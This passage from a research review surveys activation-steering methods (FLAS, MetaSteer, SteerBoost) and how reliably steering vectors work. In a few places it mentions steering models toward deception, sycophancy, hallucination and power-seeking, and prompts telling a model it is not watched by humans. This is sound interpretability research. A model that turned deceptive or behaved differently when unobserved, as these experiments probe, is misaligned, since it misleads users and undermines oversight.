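| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All answer tokens | 50 | 80 |

A multiplier of 10 breaks the model's output when the vector is added to the whole prompt, but it is well below the level that does so when the vector is added only to the answer. The KV cache probably explains much of this difference. Adding the vector to every prompt token changes the keys and values that later layers store for the prompt, so each new token attends to a distorted version of it. Adding the vector only to the answer leaves those keys and values unchanged.

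More surprisingly, steering every answer token did no more damage than steering only the last prompt token. However, Gao and colleagues stopped each answer after 32 tokens, so damage that builds up over several paragraphs would not have appeared. The thresholds also mark the strength at which the text breaks down, not the strength that best produces a concept. Still, they show that a strength tuned for one placement can be off by a factor of ten or more for another, even with the same direction. Researchers who change direction and placement together could therefore easily mistake one effect for the other.

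### FLAS: a new displacement at every token

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lets the direction vary too. Its method, flow-based activation steering (FLAS), replaces the stored vector with a small trained network called a velocity field. The network takes an activation h, a number t called the flow time, and a written description c of the concept, and outputs v(h, t, c), the direction and speed at which the activation should move.

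1. Take a token's activation at one layer (layer 20 in the main experiments) and call it h₀.
2. Compute the velocity there and move a short distance along it.
3. Compute the velocity again at the new point, and repeat until N steps are complete. The default is three.
4. Pass the final activation to the next layer in place of h₀.

Each move follows Euler's method, the simplest way of tracing a curve from its slope:

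h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c)

T is the total flow time and serves as the steering strength, since a larger T means longer steps.

A two-dimensional example shows how one fixed rule can push two tokens in different directions. Suppose the velocity at a point (x, y) is (1, t·x), with T = 2 and N = 2, so that each step has length 1 in flow time. A token at (2, 1) first moves by (1, 0) to (3, 1). At t = 1 its velocity is (1, 3), which takes it to (4, 4), so its total displacement is (2, 3). A token at (−2, 1) also first moves by (1, 0), to (−1, 1), but its next velocity is (1, −1), so its total displacement is (2, −1). The cosine similarity between the two displacements is 0.12.

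Flow time is separate from position in the text. All the steps from t = 0 to t = T happen inside one layer before the model produces the next token, and the flow restarts at t = 0 for each new token. A path that bends in flow time is therefore no evidence that steering should change between the first paragraph and the third.

The network is about the size of one extra transformer layer. It attends to the concept description and the tokens so far, then applies an MLP. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts so that the steered model gave a higher probability to example responses expressing each concept. They drew T at random between 0.5 and 2 so that users could vary the strength later, and added a penalty to stop the network from steering in the same direction for every concept. The training objective does not directly reward or penalise differences between one token's displacement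 and the next.

### How well FLAS works

The test was AxBench, where a model must work a given concept into its answer to an ordinary question. In one example, the concept is numbers and their formatting, and the question is how to take care of a wooden table. A language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. In the table example, the FLAS answer recommended oiling the table every 3–6 months and keeping the humidity at 30–50%. It received 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5.

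The benchmark doesn't check whether an answer is true. When asked why city dwellers can't see the stars, the steered model said that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky and attributed the claim to a US government agency. The answer still earned a point because it contained numbers.

| Method | What it adds | Gemma 2 2B, seen concepts | Gemma 2 2B, new concepts | Gemma 2 9B, seen concepts | Gemma 2 9B, new concepts |
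|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | One fixed vector per concept | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| HyperSteer | One generated vector, the same at every token | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | Nothing | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | A separate displacement at each token | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

FLAS did far better than difference-in-means, but its changing direction may not be the main reason, because HyperSteer achieved most of the same improvement with a fixed direction. HyperSteer uses a large trained network to produce a vector from the concept description. It computes this vector once, before the answer begins, and adds it unchanged at every token. Jin and colleagues classify it as adapting to the input but not to individual tokens. On the 9-billion-parameter model, replacing difference-in-means with HyperSteer raises the score for seen concepts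 by 0.77, and replacing HyperSteer with FLAS adds only another 0.09. On the smaller model, the two gains are 0.56 and 0.28.

These comparisons are rough. Jin and colleagues took the other methods' scores in the table from earlier publications. Those scores typically come from using the best strength for each concept, whereas FLAS used T = 2 throughout, so the older methods have an advantage. The sets of new concepts also differ, because the original list is not public.

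FLAS also had more training than difference-in-means, an advantage unrelated to changing direction. When Jin and colleagues trained it on 1,900 concepts or fewer, it scored below prompting on new concepts, though it could still treat every token differently. Activation Transport, an earlier method unrelated to ACT, could do so too, because it rescales and shifts each entry of the activation, so the change it makes depends on the activation's current value. In Jin and colleagues' own runs at layer 20, Activation Transport scored 0.144 on the smaller model and 0.270 on the larger one, slightly worse than the fixed difference-in-means vectors.

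FLAS also made generation 1.5 times slower on the smaller model and 1.4 times slower on the larger one, whereas adding a stored vector takes almost no time.

### Does FLAS need to change direction?

Jin and colleagues inspected the trained network and concluded that effective steering requires curved, multi-step interventions that vary from token to token. Their measurements support some parts of this conclusion better than others.

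In a version with ten flow steps, the paths curved. At T = 2 and T = 3, the late steps had cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another but below 0.25 with the early steps. Paths for different concepts started in a shared direction, turned sharply, and then moved toward separate regions. On the smaller model, taking several steps also improved the score for new concepts, from 0.837 with one step to 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, with no significant gain after that.

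However, the next layer receives only the end point of the path. In the toy example, adding (2, 3) in a single step would have put the first token in the same place. The path's curvature affects how the network finds a good displacement, but not whether one displacement could work for the whole text.

The comparison between tokens is more relevant. For 100 pairings of a new concept with a prompt, Jin and colleagues calculated the total displacement at each token and compared these displacements pairwise. The mean cosine similarity was 0.294, with a standard deviation of 0.133, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. The mean corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the displacements point in quite different directions.

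The displacements also have something in common, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0. If all the displacements had the same length, a vector along their average would have a cosine of roughly √0.294, or 0.54, with each of them. The mean cosine of 0.294 combines prompt tokens with answer tokens. Tokens within each group were more alike than tokens from different groups, and neighbouring tokens were more alike than distant ones. Some of the variation therefore comes from the difference between the question and the answer, and the average similarity within the answer alone is probably higher than 0.294.

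None of this proves that the variation is necessary. An ordinary transformer layer writes a different vector at every token, and the FLAS network starts training from the weights of such a layer, so one would expect its displacements to vary by default, whether or not the variation helps. Later layers may also be insensitive to much of the difference. In the toy example, if the next layer used only the first coordinate, the displacements (2, 3) and (2, −1) would have the same effect despite their cosine of 0.12.

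One could test this by averaging the displacements FLAS produces for a concept and prompt over all tokens, adding that average at every token, and measuring how far the score falls. Jin and colleagues don't report this test. Their closest experiment removed the part of the network that lets tokens exchange information, which lowered the score from 1.015 to 0.969. Each token still had its own displacement, computed from its own activation, as in the one-step version. A large drop after averaging would be strong evidence for Kang and Kim's premise. If the score barely changed, FLAS would be using a lot of computation to find a good fixed vector.

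### MetaSteer: fixed weights with changing effects

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, get a push that varies with the text without computing a displacement explicitly. They change the four matrices in each attention layer that produce the queries, keys and values and combine the heads' outputs. If W is one of these matrices, the new one is

W' = W + λABᵀ

where A and B are narrow trained matrices and λ is fixed at 1. The change is called low-rank because A and B have only 16 columns each. Whatever the input, the direct change to a query lies within the same 16-dimensional space, and the text determines only the mixture of those 16 directions.

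MetaSteer adds matrices to the model, which is a standard fine-tuning technique, so it falls between fine-tuning and steering, although removing the matrices restores the original model. It also combines attention-level and hidden-state steering, since it changes both which tokens an attention head copies from and what the head copies.

Jafari and colleagues trained MetaSteer on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one expressing a concept and one without it. They used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. MetaSteer uses one trained set of matrices for all concepts, and the user writes the desired concept into the prompt under a heading for the steering direction. It needs no new vector for a new concept, but it relies on words in the prompt, much as attention-level methods do.

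The change in attention scores follows from a short calculation. Let z_i be the activation of the current token and z_j that of an earlier one, after normalisation. The trained matrices change the query from q_i to q_i + Δq_i and the key from k_j to k_j + Δk_j. Multiplying out the new dot product gives

new score = old score + (⟨q_i, Δk_j⟩ + ⟨Δq_i, k_j⟩ + ⟨Δq_i, Δk_j⟩) / √d

Each of q_i and Δq_i is z_i times a fixed matrix, and each of k_j and Δk_j is z_j times a fixed matrix. The three terms therefore combine into one:

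new score = old score + z_i M z_jᵀ / √d

M doesn't depend on the text, but its effect on an earlier token's score depends on the current token. (In practice, each head has one such matrix for each distance between tokens, because these models also encode relative position.) Suppose M multiplies the first coordinates of the two tokens and subtracts the product of their second coordinates, and ignore the division by √d. If an earlier token is (2, 1), its score rises by 2 when the current token is (1, 0) and falls by 1 when the current token is (0, 1). Adding a fixed vector to the queries would change the earlier token's score by the same amount in both cases.

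The original attention score also has this form, with a different matrix in the middle, so the effect of any change to the query and key weights would depend on context. The formula proves that MetaSteer's effect can change as the text develops, but benchmarks are needed to tell whether those changes are useful.

Each cell below shows the result for the strongest existing method that Jafari and colleagues ran for the benchmark, followed by that for MetaSteer.

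| Model | AxBench (concepts) | CLaS-Bench (answer language) | PersonalityBench | Emotion in games (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 / 1.62 | 67.8 / 75.4 | 4.94 / 4.93 | 11 / 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.32 / 1.55 | 84.5 / 87.2 | 4.95 / 4.93 | 14 / 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.05 / 1.51 | 81.1 / 85.8 | 4.92 / 4.95 | 16 / 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.24 / 1.52 | 94.0 / 94.7 | 4.93 / 4.98 | 16 / 17 |
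| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.35 / 1.57 | 62.6 / 72.5 | 4.95 / 4.92 | 18 / 16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.53 / 1.59 | 80.4 / 81.6 | 4.94 / 4.95 | 16 / 17 |

MetaSteer won every comparison on AxBench and CLaS-Bench. On PersonalityBench it lost on three of the six models, but by tiny margins, and every score was above 4.9. In the games, models divide money while acting under an emotion, and the score measures whether their behaviour shifts in the same direction as people's. MetaSteer lost on Qwen3 1.7B both in these games and on SocialEval, a test of social decisions. On AxBench, however, grades for following the instruction fell on five of the six models, with the largest drop on Gemma 2 2B, from 1.77 to 1.47.

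On AxBench, these wins were over prompting, so they are not evidence against fixed vectors. MetaSteer's scores also can't be compared directly with those of FLAS, because prompting scored 1.05 on Gemma 2 2B in the MetaSteer results but 0.762 in the figures that Jin and colleagues used. Jafari and colleagues made one direct comparison, on Llama 3.1 8B, with SKOP, the query-steering method of Luo and colleagues. MetaSteer scored 0.6 points higher on steering and 2% higher on preserving the model's other abilities, which is a small gain for a method that changes four matrices in every layer.

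### Which concepts resemble a fixed direction?

Jafari and colleagues also measured how the average activation changed from one segment, typically a sentence, to the next in 2,550 responses from the AxBench data, each written to express some concept. They call this change velocity, but it is unrelated to the velocity in FLAS. For responses to the same instruction, the changes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.31, compared with 0.06 after shuffling the segments.

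If a concept only added the same vector to every segment, the subtraction would cancel that vector and the similarity would be 1. The actual similarity is much lower, but the responses also use different words, which changes the activations regardless of the concept. The result is therefore compatible with either a fixed or a changing steering direction.

In a more direct test, Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer with difference-in-means on 150 concepts. For each concept, they computed a difference-in-means vector from the activations at the last prompt token. They then measured the change MetaSteer made to the same activation when applying the concept, averaged it over prompts, and took its cosine similarity with the difference-in-means vector. The similarity was highest for the language of the response and for format markers such as emojis or a block of JSON. It was lower for discourse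 and argument, such as connecting points with "additionally" or answering as a debate opponent.

Even if a fixed vector is enough for writing in Korean, the measurement can't show that an argument needs a direction that changes as it develops. Jafari and colleagues took it before the model had written any of the answer, so it contains no information about changes between tokens. Averaging over prompts also reduces MetaSteer's effect to one vector per concept. A low cosine means that two fixed vectors differ, and Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that some other fixed direction might still work. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, because MetaSteer receives the concept as extra words, which also move the activation.

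Some traits also don't fit the names of their groups. The argument group includes "exactly two sentences", and the discourse group includes writing in lowercase. Yet lowercase is one of the traits that Xie produced most reliably with a constant difference-in-means vector, at 95.6%, and Xie's model is one of the six that Jafari and colleagues averaged over. Weak agreement with MetaSteer is evidently a poor guide to whether a fixed vector can produce a trait.

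## How reliably does one fixed vector work across different inputs?

Xie found that a constant vector can keep a model writing in lowercase for a whole answer. Early steering papers mostly reported success rates averaged over many prompts, which don't show how a vector affects each one. In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each prompt and found that a vector that worked on average often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs.

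### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them the work of a language model. Each dataset covers one behaviour or attitude, such as interest in science or willingness to accept a new goal. The models were Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, both now old. For each question, they calculated the model's propensity to show the trait:

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

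Here y₊ is the answer that shows the trait and y₋ is the other answer. If only these two answers are possible, m = 0 means they are equally likely, and m = 2 means the trait answer has a probability of 0.88. Tan and colleagues steered with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the values of m. The slope of this line is the steerability.

Suppose raising the multiplier from −1 to 1 moves m from −1 to 3 on one question and from 2 to 1 on another. The slopes are 2 and −0.5. Their average of 0.75 makes the vector look useful, even though it moves m in the wrong direction on the second question.

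Tan and colleagues call an input with a negative slope anti-steerable. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. The model did not necessarily switch to the unwanted answer on these inputs, because if m falls from 5 to 4, the trait answer still has a probability of 0.98. But it is hard to predict whether such a vector will raise or lower m on a new prompt.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Although the answer letters were shuffled, many vectors worked better when the trait answer was one particular letter, or "Yes" instead of "No". The favoured letter differed between datasets. These preferences explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and very little in others.

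Tan and colleagues computed vectors under a standard prompt, then tested them with added instructions such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans", or the opposite. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This is a drawback, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

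Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), even though the models differed in size and training. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, but this does not explain what makes one dataset easier to steer than another.

### When the contrast pairs disagree

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the activations used to compute each vector. For each of 36 of the datasets, Braun computed a vector for Llama 2 7B from 250 contrast pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. The vectors moved m the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

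Two properties of the training activations predicted these differences. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. The other is how well the vector's direction separates the positive activations from the negative ones. Braun projects all activations onto the line through the two group means and computes

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋) / 2)

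If the projected means are 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.25, d′ is 8 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Datasets with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

A toy example shows how disagreement between contrast pairs can produce anti-steerable inputs. Suppose four pairs give the differences (5, 0), (0, 5), (3, −4) and (−4, 3), all of length 5. The steering vector is their average, (1, 1). Suppose that on each question the model represents the trait along that question's own difference.

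| Difference for the pair | Cosine with the vector | Push towards the trait, strength 1 | Push towards the trait, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.71 | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 5) | 0.71 | 1 | 5 |
| (3, −4) | −0.14 | −0.2 | −1 |
| (−4, 3) | −0.14 | −0.2 | −1 |

The vector fits none of the pairs closely and pushes two of them backwards. Raising the strength increases the backward push, and adding more pairs in the same proportions does not change the average. Splitting the pairs into two groups and averaging each group separately works much better. The average of (5, 0) and (3, −4) is (4, −2), and the average of the other two is (−2, 4). Every pair has a cosine of 0.89 with its own group's vector.

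Averaging also shortens the vector, from a length of 5 for a single difference to about 1.4. Braun found the same effect in the real data. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and 0.25 between the differences and the steering vector. So even where steering works well, a typical pair's difference probably points about 60 degrees away from the vector.

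### How well geometry predicts success

Braun tested one old model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the analysis on six newer ones from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the positive and negative groups:

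SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr(Σ₊) + Tr(Σ₋))

Here μ is the steering vector, and Tr(Σ) is a group's total variance across all dimensions. Across combinations of dataset and layer, this signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, and directional agreement did so at 0.63 to 0.82. Pooled over all models, the correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.76, and it was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

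A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variance, which helps in deciding whether a vector is worth trying. It helps less in deciding whether to apply that vector to a particular prompt, because Bhattarai and Alhanai predict the average effect over a dataset. Some of the correlation may also come from the vector's length. When differences cancel, the vector gets shorter, so a multiplier of 1 gives a smaller push, which alone would probably lower the slope. A shorter vector can't easily explain why Braun found more questions moving the wrong way in the same datasets.

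*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), by contrast, reports that measures of separation predict steering success poorly. In its experiments, adding contrast examples shrank the raw difference between the positive and negative averages but improved steering. The two results are compatible if the measures treat noise differently. Noise in a small sample tends to lengthen the difference between the averages, so length alone is a poor guide. The signal-to-noise ratio compares that length with the spread of the data.

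Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the trait. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. They suggest that good separation predicts how well steering works because it indicates that the method has found the right direction. But they gave every artificial trait exactly one direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real trait with poor separation has a direction that the method missed or has no such direction.

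### Is a straight line too simple?

Braun favours the view that there is often no single direction to find. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation. If different questions need different shifts to turn an unwanted answer into a wanted one, no single vector will be right for all of them. Braun calls this approximation error, the error that remains even with perfect training data because adding a fixed vector is too simple a rule.

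The main evidence is a comparison of seven ways to write the contrast prompts. Some ended with the answer already filled in, some began with an instruction to show or avoid the trait, some included five worked examples, and some combined these. For the same dataset, the resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. No version was clearly the best, and with every version, steering moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way. Datasets that were hard to steer with one version also tended to be hard with the others. Braun concludes that better training data probably can't fix the unreliability.

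This conclusion is too strong, because the seven vectors often failed on different questions. Their success was highly correlated across datasets but much less so across individual questions, where some correlations were negative. If the model's representation of a question alone determined whether steering worked, the same questions should have failed with every vector. For some of the questions where one vector failed, another of the seven may have worked better.

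The comparison also weakens the case that agreement among the training differences causes steering to work. Prompts with instructions increased this agreement so much that ten pairs were typically enough to determine the vector's direction, but steering was no more reliable. Agreement may instead result from something else that makes a trait easy to steer. Braun acknowledges that the findings are correlational and that the test questions always had the same format, which may have favoured vectors from prompts that shared it.

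Braun also found that other linear directions could completely separate positive from negative activations in datasets where the steering vector's direction couldn't. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because the classifiers were trained on only 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, some direction will almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

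Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper on the same experiments. They say low agreement could mean either that the model has no consistent direction for the trait or that the training examples failed to bring it out.

### Predicting failure from the first few tokens

Multiple-choice tests measure whether the vector steers in the right direction, but in free writing it can also steer too strongly. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, using 1.4 million steered answers from three small models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They combined 150 concepts with 50 prompts and tried 45 strengths for difference-in-means vectors and 18 for vectors from a trained classifier. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing),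 successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt coherently). Its labels agreed well with those of human raters.

As the strength increased, under-steering became rarer and over-steering more common, and answers succeeded most often at intermediate strengths. Averaged over the whole range of strengths, only 16% to 22% of answers with difference-in-means vectors were successful. Tuning the strength would give better results, since that average includes strengths that were obviously too low or too high. The more serious problem is that the range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts.

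If one prompt needs a strength between 2 and 4 and another needs one between 5 and 8, no fixed strength suits both, even if the vector's direction is good for each. A strength of 3 would under-steer the second prompt, and a strength of 6 would over-steer the first.

Fan and colleagues therefore tried to predict the outcome before the model had finished its answer. Their predictor, SteerBoost, works as follows.

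1. Generate the first six tokens with steering.
2. Run the unsteered model on the prompt and those same six tokens, so that any difference in the hidden states comes from the vector.
3. Compare the two sets of hidden states at several tokens and layers. The measurements include how far steering has moved each state and how closely that movement follows the steering vector.
4. Feed the measurements to a set of decision trees, which predict under-steering, success or over-steering.

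For difference-in-means vectors, SteerBoost had a macro-F1 score of about 0.80 on new prompts for familiar concepts and about 0.70 on unfamiliar concepts. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the three outcomes (under-steering, success and over-steering). SteerBoost correctly classified at least 87% of over-steered answers, but it misclassified between 20% and 37% of successes as under-steering. The first two tokens supplied more than 75% of the predictive information, measured by how the trees used it. The direction in which the hidden states moved was more informative than how far they moved.

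Early hidden states were less important for familiar concepts than these scores suggest. On Llama 3.2 3B, a version of the predictor given only the steering strength and vector length scored 0.78 on familiar concepts, close to the full predictor's 0.80. On unfamiliar concepts, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the full predictor. Much of the predictor's success on familiar concepts may therefore come from learning which strengths suit them, while the hidden states help more when a concept is new.

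Fan and colleagues also used SteerBoost to choose a strength for each prompt. It ranked the 45 strengths by predicted chance of success, and the model wrote full answers at the most promising ones until an answer succeeded. With up to 20 attempts, this achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying all 45 strengths, while generating about 11% as many tokens. It also clearly beat the single strength that had worked best for the concept on the training prompts, but some of that advantage must come from having more attempts, since the fixed strength had only one per prompt.

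### Which failures could better data cure?

When a fixed steering strength is too weak for some prompts and too strong for others, the natural remedy is to choose a strength for each prompt. Better contrast pairs may widen the range of strengths that work, but they can't make one strength suit prompts that need different ones. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, vectors made from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before the text deteriorated. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends finding the strength at which the output breaks down and picking the best one below it, but leaves rules that adapt to the prompt for future work. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) proposes such a rule, based on how similar the steering vector is to a concept vector computed for each prompt.

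Tan and colleagues measured the slope of the steering effect over a range of multipliers. When the slope is negative, a larger multiplier generally moves the model further from the intended behavior, so a wrong strength doesn't explain most anti-steerable inputs.

Sometimes a vector has little effect because the model is already close to its limit on that input. Raising m from 0 to 1 increases the probability of the trait answer from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising m from 5 to 6 increases it only from 0.993 to 0.998. No data could fix this, and it isn't a problem if the model already does what the user wants. This limit probably explains few of the failures here, because Tan and colleagues measured logits, which have no such limit, and Fan and colleagues left out prompts on which the unsteered model already showed the concept.

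Better data helps most when the model has a good direction but the examples estimate it poorly. Random error is the easiest kind to remove, because more examples reduce it. In most of the datasets in Braun's experiments, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs, so the 250 pairs used for each vector left little random error. The remaining error is systematic, and more examples of the same kind will reproduce it. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) identifies two sources of this error, irrelevant features that happen to accompany the trait and examples that cover only part of the trait. It tries to correct the vector by subtracting the irrelevant features and adding what is missing.

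Cleaning the data is difficult because a pair that disagrees with the others may be faulty or may show a real variant of the trait. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) dropped the pairs that formed a minority group. For one concept, this helped Gemma 2 2B but hurt the much larger Gemma 3 27B, which apparently benefited from the variety. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) mixed in examples of another behaviour and used a robust average designed to discount outliers. This repaired some of the damage, but when the two behaviours were related, the robust average sometimes discounted the good examples and moved the vector further towards the wrong behaviour.

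If the trait has no single usable direction, cleaner pairs won't produce one. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test to detect this before steering. It applies the model's output stage to the activations at an earlier layer and counts how often the correct next token ranks first. Across 24 families of two-answer questions, the best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. In some cases, the test failed even though a small trained network could recover the answer from the activations. Billa takes this to mean that the activations contain the information in a form difference-in-means can't use.

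Such a failure can be specific to one layer. Steering had no effect on five types of factual and word questions in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, but it worked near the end of the model. Tan and colleagues had checked for this by repeating their layer search on the worst datasets, and almost always found the same best layer. Billa's test applies only to single-token answers, where a vector that the output stage decodes as the right token will almost certainly help. The test may be much less informative about a trait such as scepticism, which can take many forms over several sentences.

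When different inputs need different directions, computing several vectors is the most promising way to use the data. *IDEEA* (2026) clusters the positive and negative activations, matches each negative cluster with a positive one, and chooses among the resulting directions based on where the current activation lies. Using several vectors worked in the toy example, and ACT's large gain from doing so on TruthfulQA suggests that it can work in practice. But all the vectors come from examples prepared in advance, so an input unlike any of those examples may still get the wrong vector.

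## Which traits can a precomputed vector produce?

Finding out which traits a precomputed vector can produce requires building vectors for many traits and testing them. Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. Seven weeks after posting the paper, they renamed it *What Can We Actually Steer?*. The new title leaves out the original's explanation of their results, that a vector can change how a model writes but can't supply facts.

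### Fifty behaviours in five categories

The simplest behaviours were style cues, such as capital letters or double spacing. Persona archetypes included pirates and vegan advocates. The personality traits were the Big Five, a standard set in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Misalignment behaviours included deception, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). The public figures included Marie Curie and Alan Turing.

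Bas and Novak built a vector for each behaviour with the persona-vector recipe (ten contrasting prompts and 20 questions), using activations from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They added the vector at the same layer with coefficients from 1 to 20. For comparison, they prompted the same model with "You are" followed by a description of the persona and the question. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100 on how well they showed the trait, and on their coherence and relevance to the question.

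| Category | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results varied across style cues. Steering worked for double spacing, but often scored below the prompted baseline for capital letters. Among single behaviours, steering scored more than 60 points above prompting for hallucination, but 40 to 60 points below it for Marie Curie and the role of a doctor.

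Even when steering produced good trait scores, it made the answers much less coherent and relevant. Over all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering, against about 88 with prompting, and relevance averaged 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Both fell steadily as the coefficient rose, so a carefully tuned vector would do less damage than these averages suggest. Bas and Novak also warn that their judge may favour caricature, which would inflate the scores of strongly steered answers.

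### Manner without facts?

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A disposition such as neuroticism changes how a model says things, and they suspect the model represents it in a way that a single direction can easily shift. Impersonating Marie Curie also requires knowing what she discovered, and adding a "Marie Curie" vector may not call up that knowledge.

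The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it has no separate score for factual accuracy. A low trait score for Marie Curie could mean that the answer got her life wrong, didn't sound like her, or was barely coherent. The categories also don't divide neatly into manner and knowledge. Talking like a pirate, one of the archetypes, and writing in capitals are both mostly manner, but neither the archetypes nor capital letters did well.

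The choice of layer may also have hurt some categories more than others. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15 and acknowledge that other layers might suit other behaviours. Billa found with Gemma 2 2B that steering that does nothing in the middle of a model can work near its end, so a failure at one layer is weak evidence that no vector would work.

The paper's own test of different coefficients is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores in that test, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower, which is nearly the reverse of the order in the table. Only public figures scored badly in both. The results are therefore fairly strong evidence that steering with difference-in-means vectors at this layer produces poor impersonations of famous people, but much weaker evidence that a vector can't supply facts. The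 abstract, which hardly changed between the two versions, contains only the weaker claim that success depends on the type of behaviour.

A version of the explanation based on averaging seems more plausible. A vector averaged over answers to 20 questions keeps mainly what those answers share, so a fact that matters for one question gets diluted. The prompt "You are Marie Curie" stays in the context, where the model can look up whatever the current question requires, such as radium or her childhood in Warsaw. One could test this by asking the steered model biographical questions, checking the answers, and repeating the test at several layers.

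### Traits the model already shows

Some of the traits that steering can produce are ones that chat models have learned not to show. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, raising the steering strength from 0 to 2.5 in the smaller of two models increased the average score for hyperbole by 42 points, for impoliteness by 41 and for hallucination by 39. The scores for respectfulness and dependability fell slightly. A vector can hardly make a model more respectful if it is already respectful, so this result doesn't show that respectfulness lacks a direction.

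The same ceiling appears in work on personality. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) attributes the small gains in openness to base models that already favour abstract, exploratory language. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered three models of up to 8 billion parameters along eight personality dimensions and used a questionnaire to score each dimension from 0 to 100. They lowered some scores by 40 points or more but raised none by more than 10.8, because the unsteered models mostly scored between 65 and 90 already.

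This probably explains some of the success with misalignment behaviours. Hallucination and power-seeking have a lot of room to increase, and prompting may be a weak baseline for behaviours the model has learned to avoid.

### Writing preferences

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested traits that people might request from a writing assistant. They built 36 vectors for preferences in PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing, using Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each preference and each of two candidate layers, they searched for the coefficient that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at least 75 out of 100.

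Six traits were among the ten that responded best to steering in both Qwen and Llama: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten that responded worst in both: tweet style, third-person perspective, question-and-answer structure, rhyme, conditional expressions and screenplay. Results for other traits depended on the model. For example, emojis worked well in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama. When steering failed, Qwen tended to become incoherent, whereas Llama more often failed to show the trait.

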